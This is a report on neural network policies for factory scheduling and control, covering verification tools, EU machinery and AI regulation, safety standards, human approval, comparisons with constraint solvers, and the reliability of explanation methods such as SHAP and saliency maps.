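The engineer wants a proof that u never exceeds 0.25 when the pressure is between 7.8 and 8 bar. In that range, h₁ lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and h₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. The largest u these ranges allow is 1 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.3. This result is inconclusive because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which cannot occur at the same pressure. The software therefore splits the region in half. Between 7.8 and 7.9 bar the bound is 1 − 0.9 + 0.15 = 0.25, and between 7.9 and 8 bar it is 1 − 1.05 + 0.2 = 0.15. Neither bound exceeds 0.25, so three short calculations have proved the limit for all of the infinitely many pressures in the range.

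Real verifiers calculate tighter bounds and split the problem into cases by which neurons are active, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that the verification problem is NP-hard and that the bounds can be too loose to settle a question.

The feasibility of verifying a network depends as much on the size of the input region to be checked as on the size of the network, as the benchmarks of an annual competition show. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list one image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the properties to be checked concern only small changes to the pixels of particular images. The networks for which tools must prove a safety property over a whole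 bounded state space have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. A set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks falls in between, with five inputs and 13,000 parameters each. Some proofs about these networks originally took days or never finished, and the competition now allows 116 seconds for each. The benchmark closest to factory work involves estimating the remaining life of aircraft components from 400 to 800 sensor readings, and the properties to be checked mostly concern changes to a few readings at a time. None of the benchmarks described involves a factory scheduler or a process plant.

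The appliance network has 33 inputs, few enough that a limited proof seems realistic. An engineer might try to prove that the network never starts another lot of type 1 when type 3 has less than 30 minutes of stock and all other inputs are within 5% of a recorded state. Proving the same for every possible state would involve far more inputs than the whole-space problems in the competition.

The verifiers themselves can make mistakes. The winning tool solved 3,164 problems and gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the fourth-place tool gave 94 such answers. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of having tools supply proofs that other software can check.

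### From one decision to a whole run

Most verifiers examine one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still violate a safety requirement later, because small errors accumulate. Following every possible run through a model of the plant quickly requires too much computation. Policies with memory, like the compressor controller that Bezold and colleagues explained, are even harder to verify because the software must also determine which internal states the network can reach.

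Sometimes a proof about one step is enough to cover a run of any length. If every state in a safe set leads only to states in that set, a plant that starts there never leaves it. For the air tank, it would be enough to prove that no pressure up to 8 bar leads to one above 8 bar in the next step. The verifier then needs a plant model as well as the network, and the small benchmarks with two to six inputs provide both. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to check such properties with the tool that won the competition. *COOL-MC* (2026) instead applies a model checker, which can calculate the probability that a system reaches a given state, to a learned policy that schedules maintenance for a network of bridges. For a plant, that would replace the 3/n bound with a calculated failure rate, as long as someone can write down the plant's states and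 their probabilities.

The published proofs about learned schedulers concern computing clusters. *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) examined Decima, a network that decides which computing task runs next. The researchers checked whether users could get their jobs scheduled sooner by overstating the work involved up to 20-fold. Factories have the same problem when sales staff exaggerate the urgency of their orders. In most of the 298 cases, the verification software proved that overstating would not help, and in 20 it found an overstatement that would. The researchers had picked states in which two jobs were almost tied, so 20 in 298 isn't the rate in ordinary use. Each proof starts from one particular set of five or ten jobs. Proofs over several decisions take much more computation, since five possible choices at each of ten steps give up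 to 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, sequences.

Earlier work had found that DeepRM, another network for allocating computing resources, met one of three requirements and broke the other two in some cases. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proved that it always did the opposite of what those two required. It was biased towards one particular job and could fail to wait when it should. This result is useful because an engineer who had seen a few counterexamples might have taken them for rare exceptions.

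Proofs can also show where a policy goes wrong. Marzari and colleagues compare methods that map all the inputs for which a network chooses an unsafe action. For one aircraft network, an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while a method based on sampling covered about 90% of the unsafe region in under a second, with an error of less than 0.1%. On a simulated moon lander, such methods covered about three quarters of the unsafe region. A partial map is useful for retraining, but it can't be used to certify that the remaining inputs are safe.

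### What the law requires

European law requires certification mainly where a machine could hurt someone. As of December 2026, the older Machinery Directive is still in force, and the EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, the new regulation's strictest category includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning", and machines with such safety systems built in. An outside body must assess products in this category. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) adds that makers of self-evolving machinery must log safety-relevant decisions and make sure people can still intervene. The term "self-evolving" fits systems that keep learning in use more obviously than it fits a network with fixed weights.

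The EU's AI Act classes some safety components of machines as high-risk systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also narrowed the definition. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for performance optimisation or automation. The narrower definition applies from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

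EU machinery rules also apply in Northern Ireland, so a UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) explains which machines will be subject to the AI Act's requirements. The AI must be a safety component, either because of its purpose or because its failure could endanger health and safety. The machine must also belong to a class that already requires outside assessment, even if manufacturers can avoid that assessment by following agreed standards. For machines that meet both conditions, the European Commission has to write the AI Act's requirements, such as risk management and technical documentation, into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The UK government expects few machines to qualify at present.

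### What the safety standards add

Engineers mostly design safety systems to standards. The general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems is IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010), which assigns each safety function one of four integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, the lowest level allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour and the third level fewer than 10⁻⁷. By the 3/n rule, the function would have to run without a dangerous failure for 300,000 hours, or 34 years, to support the first figure and for more than 3,400 years to support the second. The standard therefore also prescribes how engineers specify, write and check the software. These methods rely on tracing each requirement to the part of the program that fulfils it, which nobody can do with a network's weights.

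ISO/IEC is still developing its guidance on AI and functional safety. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It is a technical report, so it gives engineers information but sets no requirements. A more formal specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to follow in several parts. The second part is to give guidance on the same uses of AI, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*. The third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

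The second use on that list suits most plants whose operators want a network to adjust a process. Engineers certify the interlocks, such as a pressure switch or relief valve, to the required level, and the network can remain an uncertified optimiser.

### Decisions that nobody has to certify

Most production control falls outside these rules. A network that chooses the next job, releases orders or sequences lots on the appliance line has no safety function, and its failure normally endangers nobody. It can cause a deadlock, ignore a product type for a week or fill a warehouse with the wrong parts without violating the rules. The plant, its suppliers and its customers settle problems such as scrap and late deliveries among themselves.

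Some cases are less clear. The provider's stated purpose for a reactor's temperature controller may be only to raise yield, which suggests that it is not a safety component, yet its failure could injure people if the separate protection is inadequate. A dispatching policy that overworks a machine damages property, which the definition of a safety function mentions, but the policy's purpose is not to prevent such damage. Even if either network counted as a safety component, the AI rules for machinery would apply to it only as part of a machine that already needs outside assessment.

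For these decisions, a plant has to set its own standard of proof, for instance in a purchase contract that could specify the range of loads and product mixes, the events that count as failures, the number of clean test runs required, and the changes that require a new test. The contract should also state who may approve the network. Liu and colleagues argue that better performance alone does not justify giving a model more authority to release schedules, and found no common basis in the literature for comparing how such systems perform over years in the field. A supplier can offer test results for its own network, but the buyer therefore has little independent evidence to compare them with.

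## The case for leaving decisions to people or conventional methods

A plant without independent evidence about a network can decline to give it control. It can have a person approve or reject whatever the network recommends, or it can keep its dispatching rules and optimisation software instead. Supporters of human approval think networks give useful advice but should not make the final decision, while supporters of conventional methods think networks improve production too little to justify accepting an opaque model.

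### Knowledge that is missing from the data

People who work in a plant know things that nobody has entered into its computers. A planner may have heard that a machine has been running hot since Monday, or that a customer would accept a later delivery, and may reject a schedule because of it. Neither the network nor its simulator can take such facts into account. Human approval could therefore stop undesired behaviour that a shield cannot stop because nobody wrote a rule against it.

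*Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions* (Heider, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a large multinational manufacturer whose databases have gaps. The assumptions behind a computed schedule are therefore sometimes wrong, and planners correct the output of a simple planning program by hand every day. Because the company intends to replace that program, the researchers, from the University of Augsburg, gave a 31-question survey to all 11 planners for its German plants.

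The planned replacement relies mainly on evolutionary search, the family of methods that includes genetic algorithms, and is not a neural network. For one task, repairing the plan after a late delivery, a constraint solver already finds the best solution. But planners cannot easily see why either method ranks one schedule above another, so the planners' answers are relevant to neural networks too.

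All 11 thought that AI could help them, and nine thought it could do so in many tasks. But six would not trust a repaired plan without additional information, and eight would not trust the daily job order, which the company fixes three to ten days ahead. They did not demand a fully transparent method, and for repairs all 11 would be satisfied with good ratings on the relevant measures, a description of the plan and the reasons for the ratings. Eight wanted to know why a plan might break a constraint and still be worth choosing, and seven wanted to see the best three plans, not just one. Eight also asked for a detailed description of the algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with the request from nine that everything about the search fit in a tooltip.

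Shapley values would not suit these planners. Based on small pilot tests, Heider and colleagues expect that planners would need extensive training to use them, and the company probably has neither the budget nor the time for that.

Three planners felt their jobs were acutely threatened, and two more expected this within 10 to 15 years. Those who were less worried mostly wrote that people were still better at the task, had knowledge that the computer systems lacked, or would have to supervise the software. Some expected a shrinking workforce to offset any lost jobs. Planners have a personal interest in keeping the final decision, but their point about missing knowledge is still valid, and the researchers found the same gaps.

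### Erlangen and the factory agents of 2026

Siemens makes more than a thousand different products a year at its electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, so rush orders and changeovers are frequent. NVIDIA (2026) describes how software agents built around a large language model help plan rush orders there. The agents run simulations in Siemens software that account for costs, existing orders, supplies and the set-up of the lines. A planner would otherwise have to query a separate system for each. According to Леви, in *Окончательное решение остается за человеком* ("The final decision remains with a person") in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the AI planner proposes several ways to fulfil an order. Staff test them on a digital copy of the factory before anything changes on the real lines. A person then decides, and a fully autonomous factory remains a goal.

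The digital copy makes the person's task easier, because comparing the predicted effects of three plans takes less expertise than judging three lists of jobs. It also limits the damage from a language model's errors, since the predicted costs and delays come from a simulator. But if the copy doesn't include the overheating machine, all three predictions will be wrong in the same way, and only somebody who knows about the machine will notice. Any reasons the language model writes for a plan are post-hoc explanations from another opaque network.

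NVIDIA offers the underlying design, the Factory Operations Blueprint, to other manufacturers through an early-access programme. It describes agents that monitor production, look for bottlenecks, investigate defects and direct fleets of robots. The developers who install the system choose which decisions need an operator's review, so a planner could have full control at one plant and be largely bypassed at another that uses the same product.

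In NVIDIA's example, a camera on a circuit-board line raises an alert. The agents arrange a second inspection, have a robot take the board to a repair station, and search for the cause. They then write a report with evidence and a recommended correction. Moving one board unnecessarily does little harm, so a plant could reasonably let agents do that without approval. Changing the line's settings could spoil every board that follows, and in the example the agents only recommend a correction.

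It is much less clear how well such agents perform. NVIDIA says the system can cut costs by up to 20%, but this is a seller's upper figure. It also doesn't separate the agents' contribution from that of the simulations, which planners could run themselves. Methods for testing such agents are still under discussion. Reliability testing was a theme of a forum in Beijing in early December 2026, according to CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026).

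### Time to check

Human approval works only if the person has time to think. For a rush order or a daily plan, a planner usually has minutes or hours. Dispatching can leave far less time. If every operation takes an hour, a plant with ten machines needs a new decision every six minutes, and a supervisor can consider each one. With 1,000 machines, roughly the size of the chip plant that Stöckermann and colleagues simulated, a decision comes up every 3.6 seconds. If checking one takes 30 seconds, the plant needs nine people who do nothing else. Process control has a similar problem, since the cooling network that Stobert and colleagues explained makes decisions 720 times a day.

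A large plant could ask for a person's approval only in exceptional cases. If 2% of decisions in the 1,000-machine plant go to a person, one arrives every three minutes, which is manageable. The network's own probabilities are a poor guide for selecting these decisions, since they can be just as high in unfamiliar states as in familiar ones. Fixed criteria work better, such as selecting any choice that delays an urgent order or leaves a product type with less than an hour of stock. However, the main reason for involving a person was to protect the plant against problems that nobody foresaw, and fixed criteria remove that protection.

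Even with enough time, people may stop checking. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily automation bias, and they have found it in simulated cockpits and elsewhere. The planners in the Augsburg study, however, said that without explanations they would recheck every proposal or ignore the proposals altogether. For plan repairs, none would trust the system merely because it had done well before. But they said this before they had worked with the new system, and they were more trusting about the daily job order. All 11 would expect the system to keep performing well there if it had done so in the past and described its plans and its search. A long run of good proposals with neat descriptions might also lead a busy planner to approve the next one without reading it.

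Suppose five of every 1,000 proposals would do harm, and a planner recognises a harmful proposal four times out of five when examining it. If the planner examines every proposal, one harmful proposal gets through. If the planner examines only one in ten and approves the rest, between four and five get through, so human approval prevents little harm even though the planner still signs every plan. To measure this, a plant can add a few deliberately faulty proposals to the queue, count how many the planner approves, and withdraw those before they reach the floor.

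Overruling a network's good advice also costs money. Mayerhoff and Schmidt list several studies in which networks outperformed people. In one, the network's decisions cost 5% less in total than experienced planners' past decisions, and in another, a network balanced workloads 19.6% better than manual planning. Heider and colleagues add that checking an explanation must take much less time than making the plan by hand; otherwise, the plant pays for the software and saves no work.

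### How often networks win, and against what

Supporters of conventional methods would avoid having to supervise a network at all. The obvious objection is that networks usually outperform conventional methods in published comparisons. *Neural agent-based production planning and control* (Panzer, Bender and Gronau, 2022) reviewed 129 papers on neural networks in planning, forecasting and control. The network did better than the conventional method in 89% of the 96 benchmark comparisons, not counting ties as wins. For production control alone, the figure was 87% of 30 comparisons.

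These percentages show how often networks outperformed other methods, but a network that finishes 0.1% sooner counts as much as one that finishes 20% sooner. Many of the competing methods were also weak. Mayerhoff and Schmidt found that studies mostly compare networks with dispatching rules such as "first in, first out" and less often with optimisation methods. Researchers also have little incentive to publish a network that performed worse. Rinciog and Meyer (2021) point out in *Towards Standardising Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Production Scheduling Problems* that outsiders often cannot repeat the tests because many studies rely on simulations whose code is unavailable. None of the 38 papers on production control in the 2022 review went beyond simulation.

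Rînciog (2023), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Production Scheduling*, ran a more demanding comparison. The thesis uses two simulated shops in which 100 jobs arrive over time. In one shop, the scheduler can choose between machines for an operation, while in the other each operation has a fixed machine. Two learned schedulers selected dispatching rules: a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each choice, and a version of AlphaGo Zero, which combines a network with a search through possible futures. Their opponents included ten dispatching rules and three stronger methods:

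- constraint programming that replans during the run but looks only a few operations ahead;
- simulation search, which tries each rule on a copy of the simulation and applies the one that would finish earliest;
- a tree search like AlphaGo Zero's, but without a network.

The table gives the average time to finish all the jobs over 6,000 test runs in each shop, in simulated time units.

| Method | Choice of machines | Fixed machines |
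|---|---|---|
| Constraint programming | 6,543 | 11,600 |
| Simulation search | 7,118 | 11,598 |
| Tree search without a network | 7,159 | 11,599 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 7,253 | 11,616 |
| Shortest processing time | 7,258 | 11,613 |
| Deep Q-network | 7,281 | 11,615 |
| Random choice of job | 8,805 | 11,618 |

In the shop with a choice of machines, the better network beat the "shortest processing time" rule by less than 0.1%. Constraint programming finished almost 10% sooner than that network, but much of its lead may come from also choosing the machines, which the networks left to a fixed rule. Simulation search used the same fixed rule and still beat the network by 1.9%.

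The shop with fixed machines is a poor test of any scheduler, since even random choices came within 0.2% of the best result. It does show that counting wins can mislead. When Rînciog compared the networks only with simple rules, AlphaGo Zero won about 1,700 of the 6,000 runs, more than any other method, but four of the rules had a better average.

Simulation search particularly weakens the case for networks, because it needs the same simulator that a plant has to build to train one. It also gives a reason for each choice that a supervisor can check, which is the predicted finishing time under every rule. Speed is not a major obstacle in these shops. The constraint-programming method took about three minutes of computing for a complete run of some 200 decisions, or less than a second per decision. Tree search, the slowest method, took about six seconds per decision.

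For the thesis, Rînciog trained a single AlphaGo Zero scheduler, with some settings borrowed from the deep Q-network, and notes that other designs might do better. The results therefore do not show that simple rules are at least as good as networks in general. Researchers have since built stronger networks, and solvers need to be compared with those.

### Networks against modern solvers

On small problems, a solver can prove that its schedule is the best possible, which no network can do. *Exact SAT and Constraint Programming for Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) tests this on job shops with a time-varying limit on electrical power. For up to ten jobs and 40 operations, a constraint-programming solver proved the best schedule in under 25 seconds. A method based on logical satisfiability also solved every problem, but needed up to 15 minutes. Two solvers that used mixed-integer programming, an older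 approach based on linear equations and whole-number variables, reached the one-hour limit on several problems without a proof. The type of solver therefore matters a great deal, and outperforming a badly chosen one is weak evidence in favour of a network.

For seven problems, a 2017 study had reported schedules shorter than the minimum established by these proofs, in one case 298 time units when the minimum was 343. Those schedules cannot have been valid unless the study interpreted the power limits differently.

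Even researchers who develop learned schedulers compare them with solvers. *Learning Flexible Job Shop Scheduling under Limited Buffers and Material Kitting Constraints* (2026) uses as its reference the best schedule that CP-SAT, a free constraint solver from Google, finds in 30 minutes. Hu and colleagues call the same solver nearly optimal when given an hour to run. Yet on the largest problems in their comparison, with 100 jobs, the best network produced shorter schedules than the solver did.

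Zhang, Kannan and Zhang (2026), in *SLAB*, locate this crossover more precisely. They simulate a factory with 25 stations that makes room-sized building modules. After casting, waterproofing and painting, a module must wait 12 to 48 hours, and its station can work on others in the meantime. They train a network on orders of ten modules and compare it with CP-SAT, which starts from the schedule produced by the "shortest processing time" rule and tries to improve it.

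| Modules in the order | CP-SAT's computing time | Network's schedule compared with CP-SAT's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 minutes | 4.0% longer |
| 20 | 5 minutes | 0.7% longer |
| 50 | 10 minutes | 6.6% shorter |
| 80 | 10 minutes | 7.6% shorter |

The network took 13 seconds on one processor core to schedule 80 modules. Its schedule was 8.1% shorter than the simple rule's, so ten minutes of solving had improved the rule's schedule by only about half a per cent. This is one of the better results for a learned scheduler, because the baseline was strong and the improvement is large enough to matter.

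However, the time limit favoured the network. A factory where concrete cures for at least a day could run a solver all night on a larger computer, and a ten-minute run on four cores is weak evidence of what the solver would find by morning. A plant could also start the solver from the network's schedule. The solver would check every written constraint and return that schedule or a better one. The network would supply only a first draft, so its opacity would matter much less.

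A solver is also easier to adapt when somebody discovers a missing requirement. An engineer can include the waits by adding them to the solver's constraints. Three existing networks had no such step. After their plans were repaired to respect the waits, the plans were 42% to 133% longer than the schedules the same networks produced with the waits built into the simulator. However, the finished network handled a 1.5-fold increase in all the waits without retraining.

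Language models have also recently strengthened the case for conventional methods. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) tests a scheduling program written by AI agents. The program uses simulated annealing, a standard search method that at first accepts some changes for the worse and gradually stops doing so. On problems where two vehicles carry jobs between machines, the solver CP-SAT produced schedules 6% to 112% longer than the program's median result. The program ran for 20 minutes on one thread and CP-SAT for ten minutes on eight, so the program used a quarter of the processor time but took twice as long. It did less well on a set of problems with long processing times, for which nobody had tuned it. On several of these, its results were up to 2.3% above the best possible. The AI agents that wrote the program are opaque,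 but engineers can read and test its code, and planners can inspect the complete schedule it produces.

### When a plan goes out of date

A good schedule is useless if the plant has changed by the time the solver finishes. If disruptions occur at random, on average once every τ minutes, the chance that none occurs during T minutes of computing is

exp(−T/τ).

With one disruption an hour, a ten-minute calculation has an 85% chance of finishing undisturbed. With one every two minutes, that chance falls below 1%, while a network that needs 13 seconds still has a chance of about 90%. These figures exaggerate the network's advantage, because some disruptions barely affect the plan and a solver can often repair its previous schedule instead of starting again. Even so, the value of speed depends on how often disruptions occur.

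Mayerhoff and Schmidt report that neural networks can plan much faster than simulated annealing. In one study, a group of networks produced a plan in 84 seconds, while simulated annealing took three hours. In another, a network achieved 98% of the quality of simulated annealing in 2% of the time. They conclude that the industrial value of such networks lies in reacting to disturbances almost at once, not in making slightly better plans in advance.

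Zhang and colleagues tested this on orders of 50 modules with six types of disruption. For five of these types, replanning with the network gave the shortest average schedule, ahead of dispatching rules, a genetic algorithm and pushing the old plan back. They also gave the CP-SAT solver 30 seconds to reschedule the remaining work. The network did better than the solver after an urgent new module, a material delay or a cancellation. The solver did better after a short station breakdown, so a network is not always the best choice, even for quick reactions.

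A plant that cannot wait for a solver can still use dispatching rules, which react faster than any network. The benefit of accepting an opaque network is its improvement over those rules. That improvement was 8.1% on the largest orders in the module factory, where the comparison was with a simple textbook rule, but at most a few per cent in the chip plant, where experts had tuned the rules. A plant that has never tuned its rules should do so before training a network, since tuning may provide some of the improvement it hopes for without an opaque model.

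## Does understanding a policy let people predict its failures?

Supporters of explanations and readable policies expect that people who understand a policy will notice its faults before they cause trouble in the plant. Supporters of limits and tests doubt this and would rather measure what the policy does. The two sides often argue about different claims, because "understanding helps" can mean three things. It can mean that an explanation is true to the network, so that the inputs it names really drive the decision; that it helps a person decide better; or that it lets a person foresee a failure in a situation nobody has tried. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, a hint that is only roughly true can still help a worker, and a planner who knows exactly why a policy made every past choice may still fail to foresee a jam next week.

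### An input that decides everything and gets no credit

Attributions divide the credit for a decision among the inputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows that this division can mislead, using a model small enough to check by hand. Translated into dispatching, the model always gives an urgent job a score of 1. Any other job scores 1.5 if its next machine is idle and −0.5 if that machine is busy.

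Consider an urgent job whose next machine is idle. It scores 1, and would score 1 whatever the machine was doing, so urgency alone settles the result. If all four combinations of the two facts are equally common, the average scores are:

| What is known about the job | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 |
| It is urgent | 1 |
| Its next machine is idle | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

Urgency adds 0.25 if it becomes known first and subtracts 0.25 if it becomes known second, so its Shapley value is zero. The idle machine's Shapley value is 0.25. A planner who read these values would conclude that the idle machine mattered and urgency did not.

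Similar cases occur in other models. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which the input with the largest Shapley value plays no part in the decision. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the result to smooth functions, which are closer to neural networks.

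Létoffé and colleagues argue that popularity does not establish rigour. They are replying to the defence that SHAP has contributed to important discoveries and that its founding paper has more than 34,000 citations. A better defence is that SHAP's supporters and critics mean different things by importance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) lists the definition of relevance among the possible objections to this line of criticism. The zero for urgency is a correct average of +0.25 and −0.25, but the usual Shapley value doesn't tell a planner that urgency is the fact that would have to change for the score to change.

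Létoffé and colleagues propose a corrected score. In the Shapley formula, they replace the average output v(S) with a value that is 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the same result, and 0 otherwise. Urgency then scores 1 and the idle machine scores 0. They compared the top-ranked inputs under the two scores on 11 data sets, measuring overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small data set about flowers. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the simplest models but fair for most of the others.

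For complex models, the software checks the guarantee only on a sample of cases. A finding that urgency determines the score then means that it did so in every sampled case, so plant operators who are worried about unfamiliar states still have to test those.

### What one explanation can rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows more generally that, for flexible models such as neural networks, an attribution method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. Linear means that the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of each model's attributions. Both are among the four conditions behind Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes along a path from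 a baseline state to the actual one, also meets both.

For example, suppose a policy scores a queue only by its length, the average score is 40, and a queue of 12 jobs scores 70. Completeness requires an attribution of +30, whether the network's score keeps rising as the queue grows or peaks at 12 jobs and collapses at 15. An engineer who wants to know whether the policy will still serve the queue at 15 jobs can run it with 15 as the input. This is essentially the paper's remedy, which is to decide on the question and then run the model repeatedly on inputs that answer it. Switching attribution methods may not help much, because *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods which satisfy the usual conditions tend to produce similar attributions.

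In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be, meaning that the models that fit both the decision and the explanation form a less complex set than those that fit the decision alone. By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model is known only to be differentiable, and SHAP values are uninformative if it is known only to be a decision tree, with no limit on its depth.

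Günther and colleagues also prove that explanations become informative once something else is known about the model. Suppose the slope of a score with respect to stock is −40 when the stock is 0.1. From this alone, the score at 0.2 could be anything. If the supplier also guarantees that the slope changes by at most 100 per unit of stock, the score at 0.2 must be 3.5 to 4.5 points lower than at 0.1. A plant could ask for such a bound along with the explanation. Günther and colleagues suspect that a model with useful explanations for all its inputs must be simple. If so, this is a better argument for using readable policies than for explaining opaque ones.

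Retraining can also change which inputs a network appears to rely on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. Which of two such inputs ranks first is effectively a coin flip. In a plant where stock and unmet demand move together, this month's network might appear to rely on stock and next month's on unmet demand, even though they produce nearly the same schedules. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over many trained models. The average is a steadier guide to which information matters in the plant, but the plant runs only one of those networks, and that one may differ from the average.

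### Testing saliency maps

The evidence so far concerns single predictions. The best-known test of policies that act repeatedly comes from video games, where researchers use saliency maps to show how much each part of the screen influences a decision. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and can score quickly by opening a tunnel and sending the ball behind the wall. Saliency maps of one trained agent highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim there.

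Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this by mirroring the wall so that the tunnel was on the other side, and in a second test also mirroring the ball and paddle. If the agent recognised tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel, but it did not. They also found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used such maps as evidence, and only three had further experimental support. They conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by changing the situation. In the appliance-line study, the researchers wrote down hypotheses but did not test them this way.

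Researchers still lack a good standard for checking these maps. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out that the creators of one method compared its maps with human eye movements, which show where people look and not what the network computes. The paper offers a simulated games console as a better test because the console's workings are completely known.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) studies networks that plan delivery routes. This task is closer to production control, because choosing the next customer for a vehicle is much like choosing the next job for a machine. For one type of network, plain gradients assigned about 60% of the importance to capacity and demand, while Integrated Gradients assigned the largest share, over 40%, to delivery time windows. The explanation a dispatcher gets therefore depends on the method used. Afifi argues that this is a reason to judge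 explanations by several criteria, not a flaw in any one method.

One of these criteria compares the trained network with a copy that has random weights. For each network, the software disturbs the data of the customer that the explanation ranks highest and records how often the network's choice changes. If the choice changes just as often in the copy, the explanation reflects the network's structure rather than anything the network learned. Networks built to process graphs did better on this test than a standard attention network.

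Afifi also generated what-if explanations, such as how much later a deadline would have to be for the network to choose another customer. The software reruns the network to check each explanation, so a confirmed one is certainly true for that state. For networks trained with a strict action mask, the method gave no useful explanations of what would make a forbidden choice feasible. It did for networks that were penalised for infeasible choices instead, but their routes were one to one and a half percentage points further from the best known.

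### Explanations in real factories

An imperfect explanation may still be useful. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The 48 workers included in the analysis each had 35 minutes to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw a reference image of a good board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. Only some workers also saw a heatmap that marked where the AI suspected a defect.

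| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |

The heatmap improved workers' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on good and defective boards, by 7.7 percentage points without slowing them down. But workers with heatmaps did only slightly better on average than the AI alone, while workers without them did clearly worse. Much of the benefit came from workers no longer overruling the AI when it was right. There is less evidence on whether heatmaps help workers catch the AI's mistakes, because its accuracy figures imply that it misjudged only five of the 200 boards.

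In a parallel experiment with 113 radiologists and 50 chest X-rays, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but radiologists who had them overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without. The AI again made only five mistakes, so the difference may be due to chance, but it is consistent with heatmaps making people more inclined to agree with the AI, whether it is right or wrong. A factory worker can compare the marked spot with the reference image to see whether a component is missing. It is harder to check a shadow on a lung or a dispatching decision whose effects appear hours later.

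Explanations can also help engineers find the causes of bad output. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) worked with the chipmaker Hitachi ABB and trained a model to predict yield, the share of good chips, from 3,614 measurements on 1,197 production batches. SHAP values pointed to two of the plant's 200 processes, an implantation step and an etching step, and to better machines for each. The company then split 24 wafers from a new batch into four groups of six. The yields below are on a scale where 0 is the worst past batch and 100 is the best.

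| Machines used | Yield |
|---|---|
| Poor machine for both steps | 38.2 |
| Better machine for implantation only | 50.6 |
| Better machine for etching only | 85.7 |
| Better machine for both | 86.0 |

The first group used the worst machines, so the gap of almost 48 points exaggerates the benefit. Against the historical average of 82.1, the company put the reduction in yield loss at 21.7%. When it later used the method on another product, yield loss fell by 51.3%, but this figure compares the months before and after the change, so other changes may have contributed. The plant's experts also found plausible physical causes. Particles from two implantation machines were ruining chips, and the loading mechanism of one type of etching machine was scratching the wafers. In a standard linear model that the researchers fitted for comparison, the etching step had no influence on yield.

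Here an explanation led engineers to a fault, which they fixed, a success that the studies of explained controllers lack. But the fault was in the machines, not in the model, which was a collection of decision trees rather than a neural network and did not control anything. The engineers also used the SHAP values as Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps, to suggest where to look, and relied on an experiment for proof.

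*AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports a similar case with a readable model. Engineers at another chipmaker wanted a small decision tree to predict etching quality. Information from a neural network improved the tree's performance by about 13%. The engineers used the tree to decide which pressures and acid concentrations to control more tightly, and the share of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.

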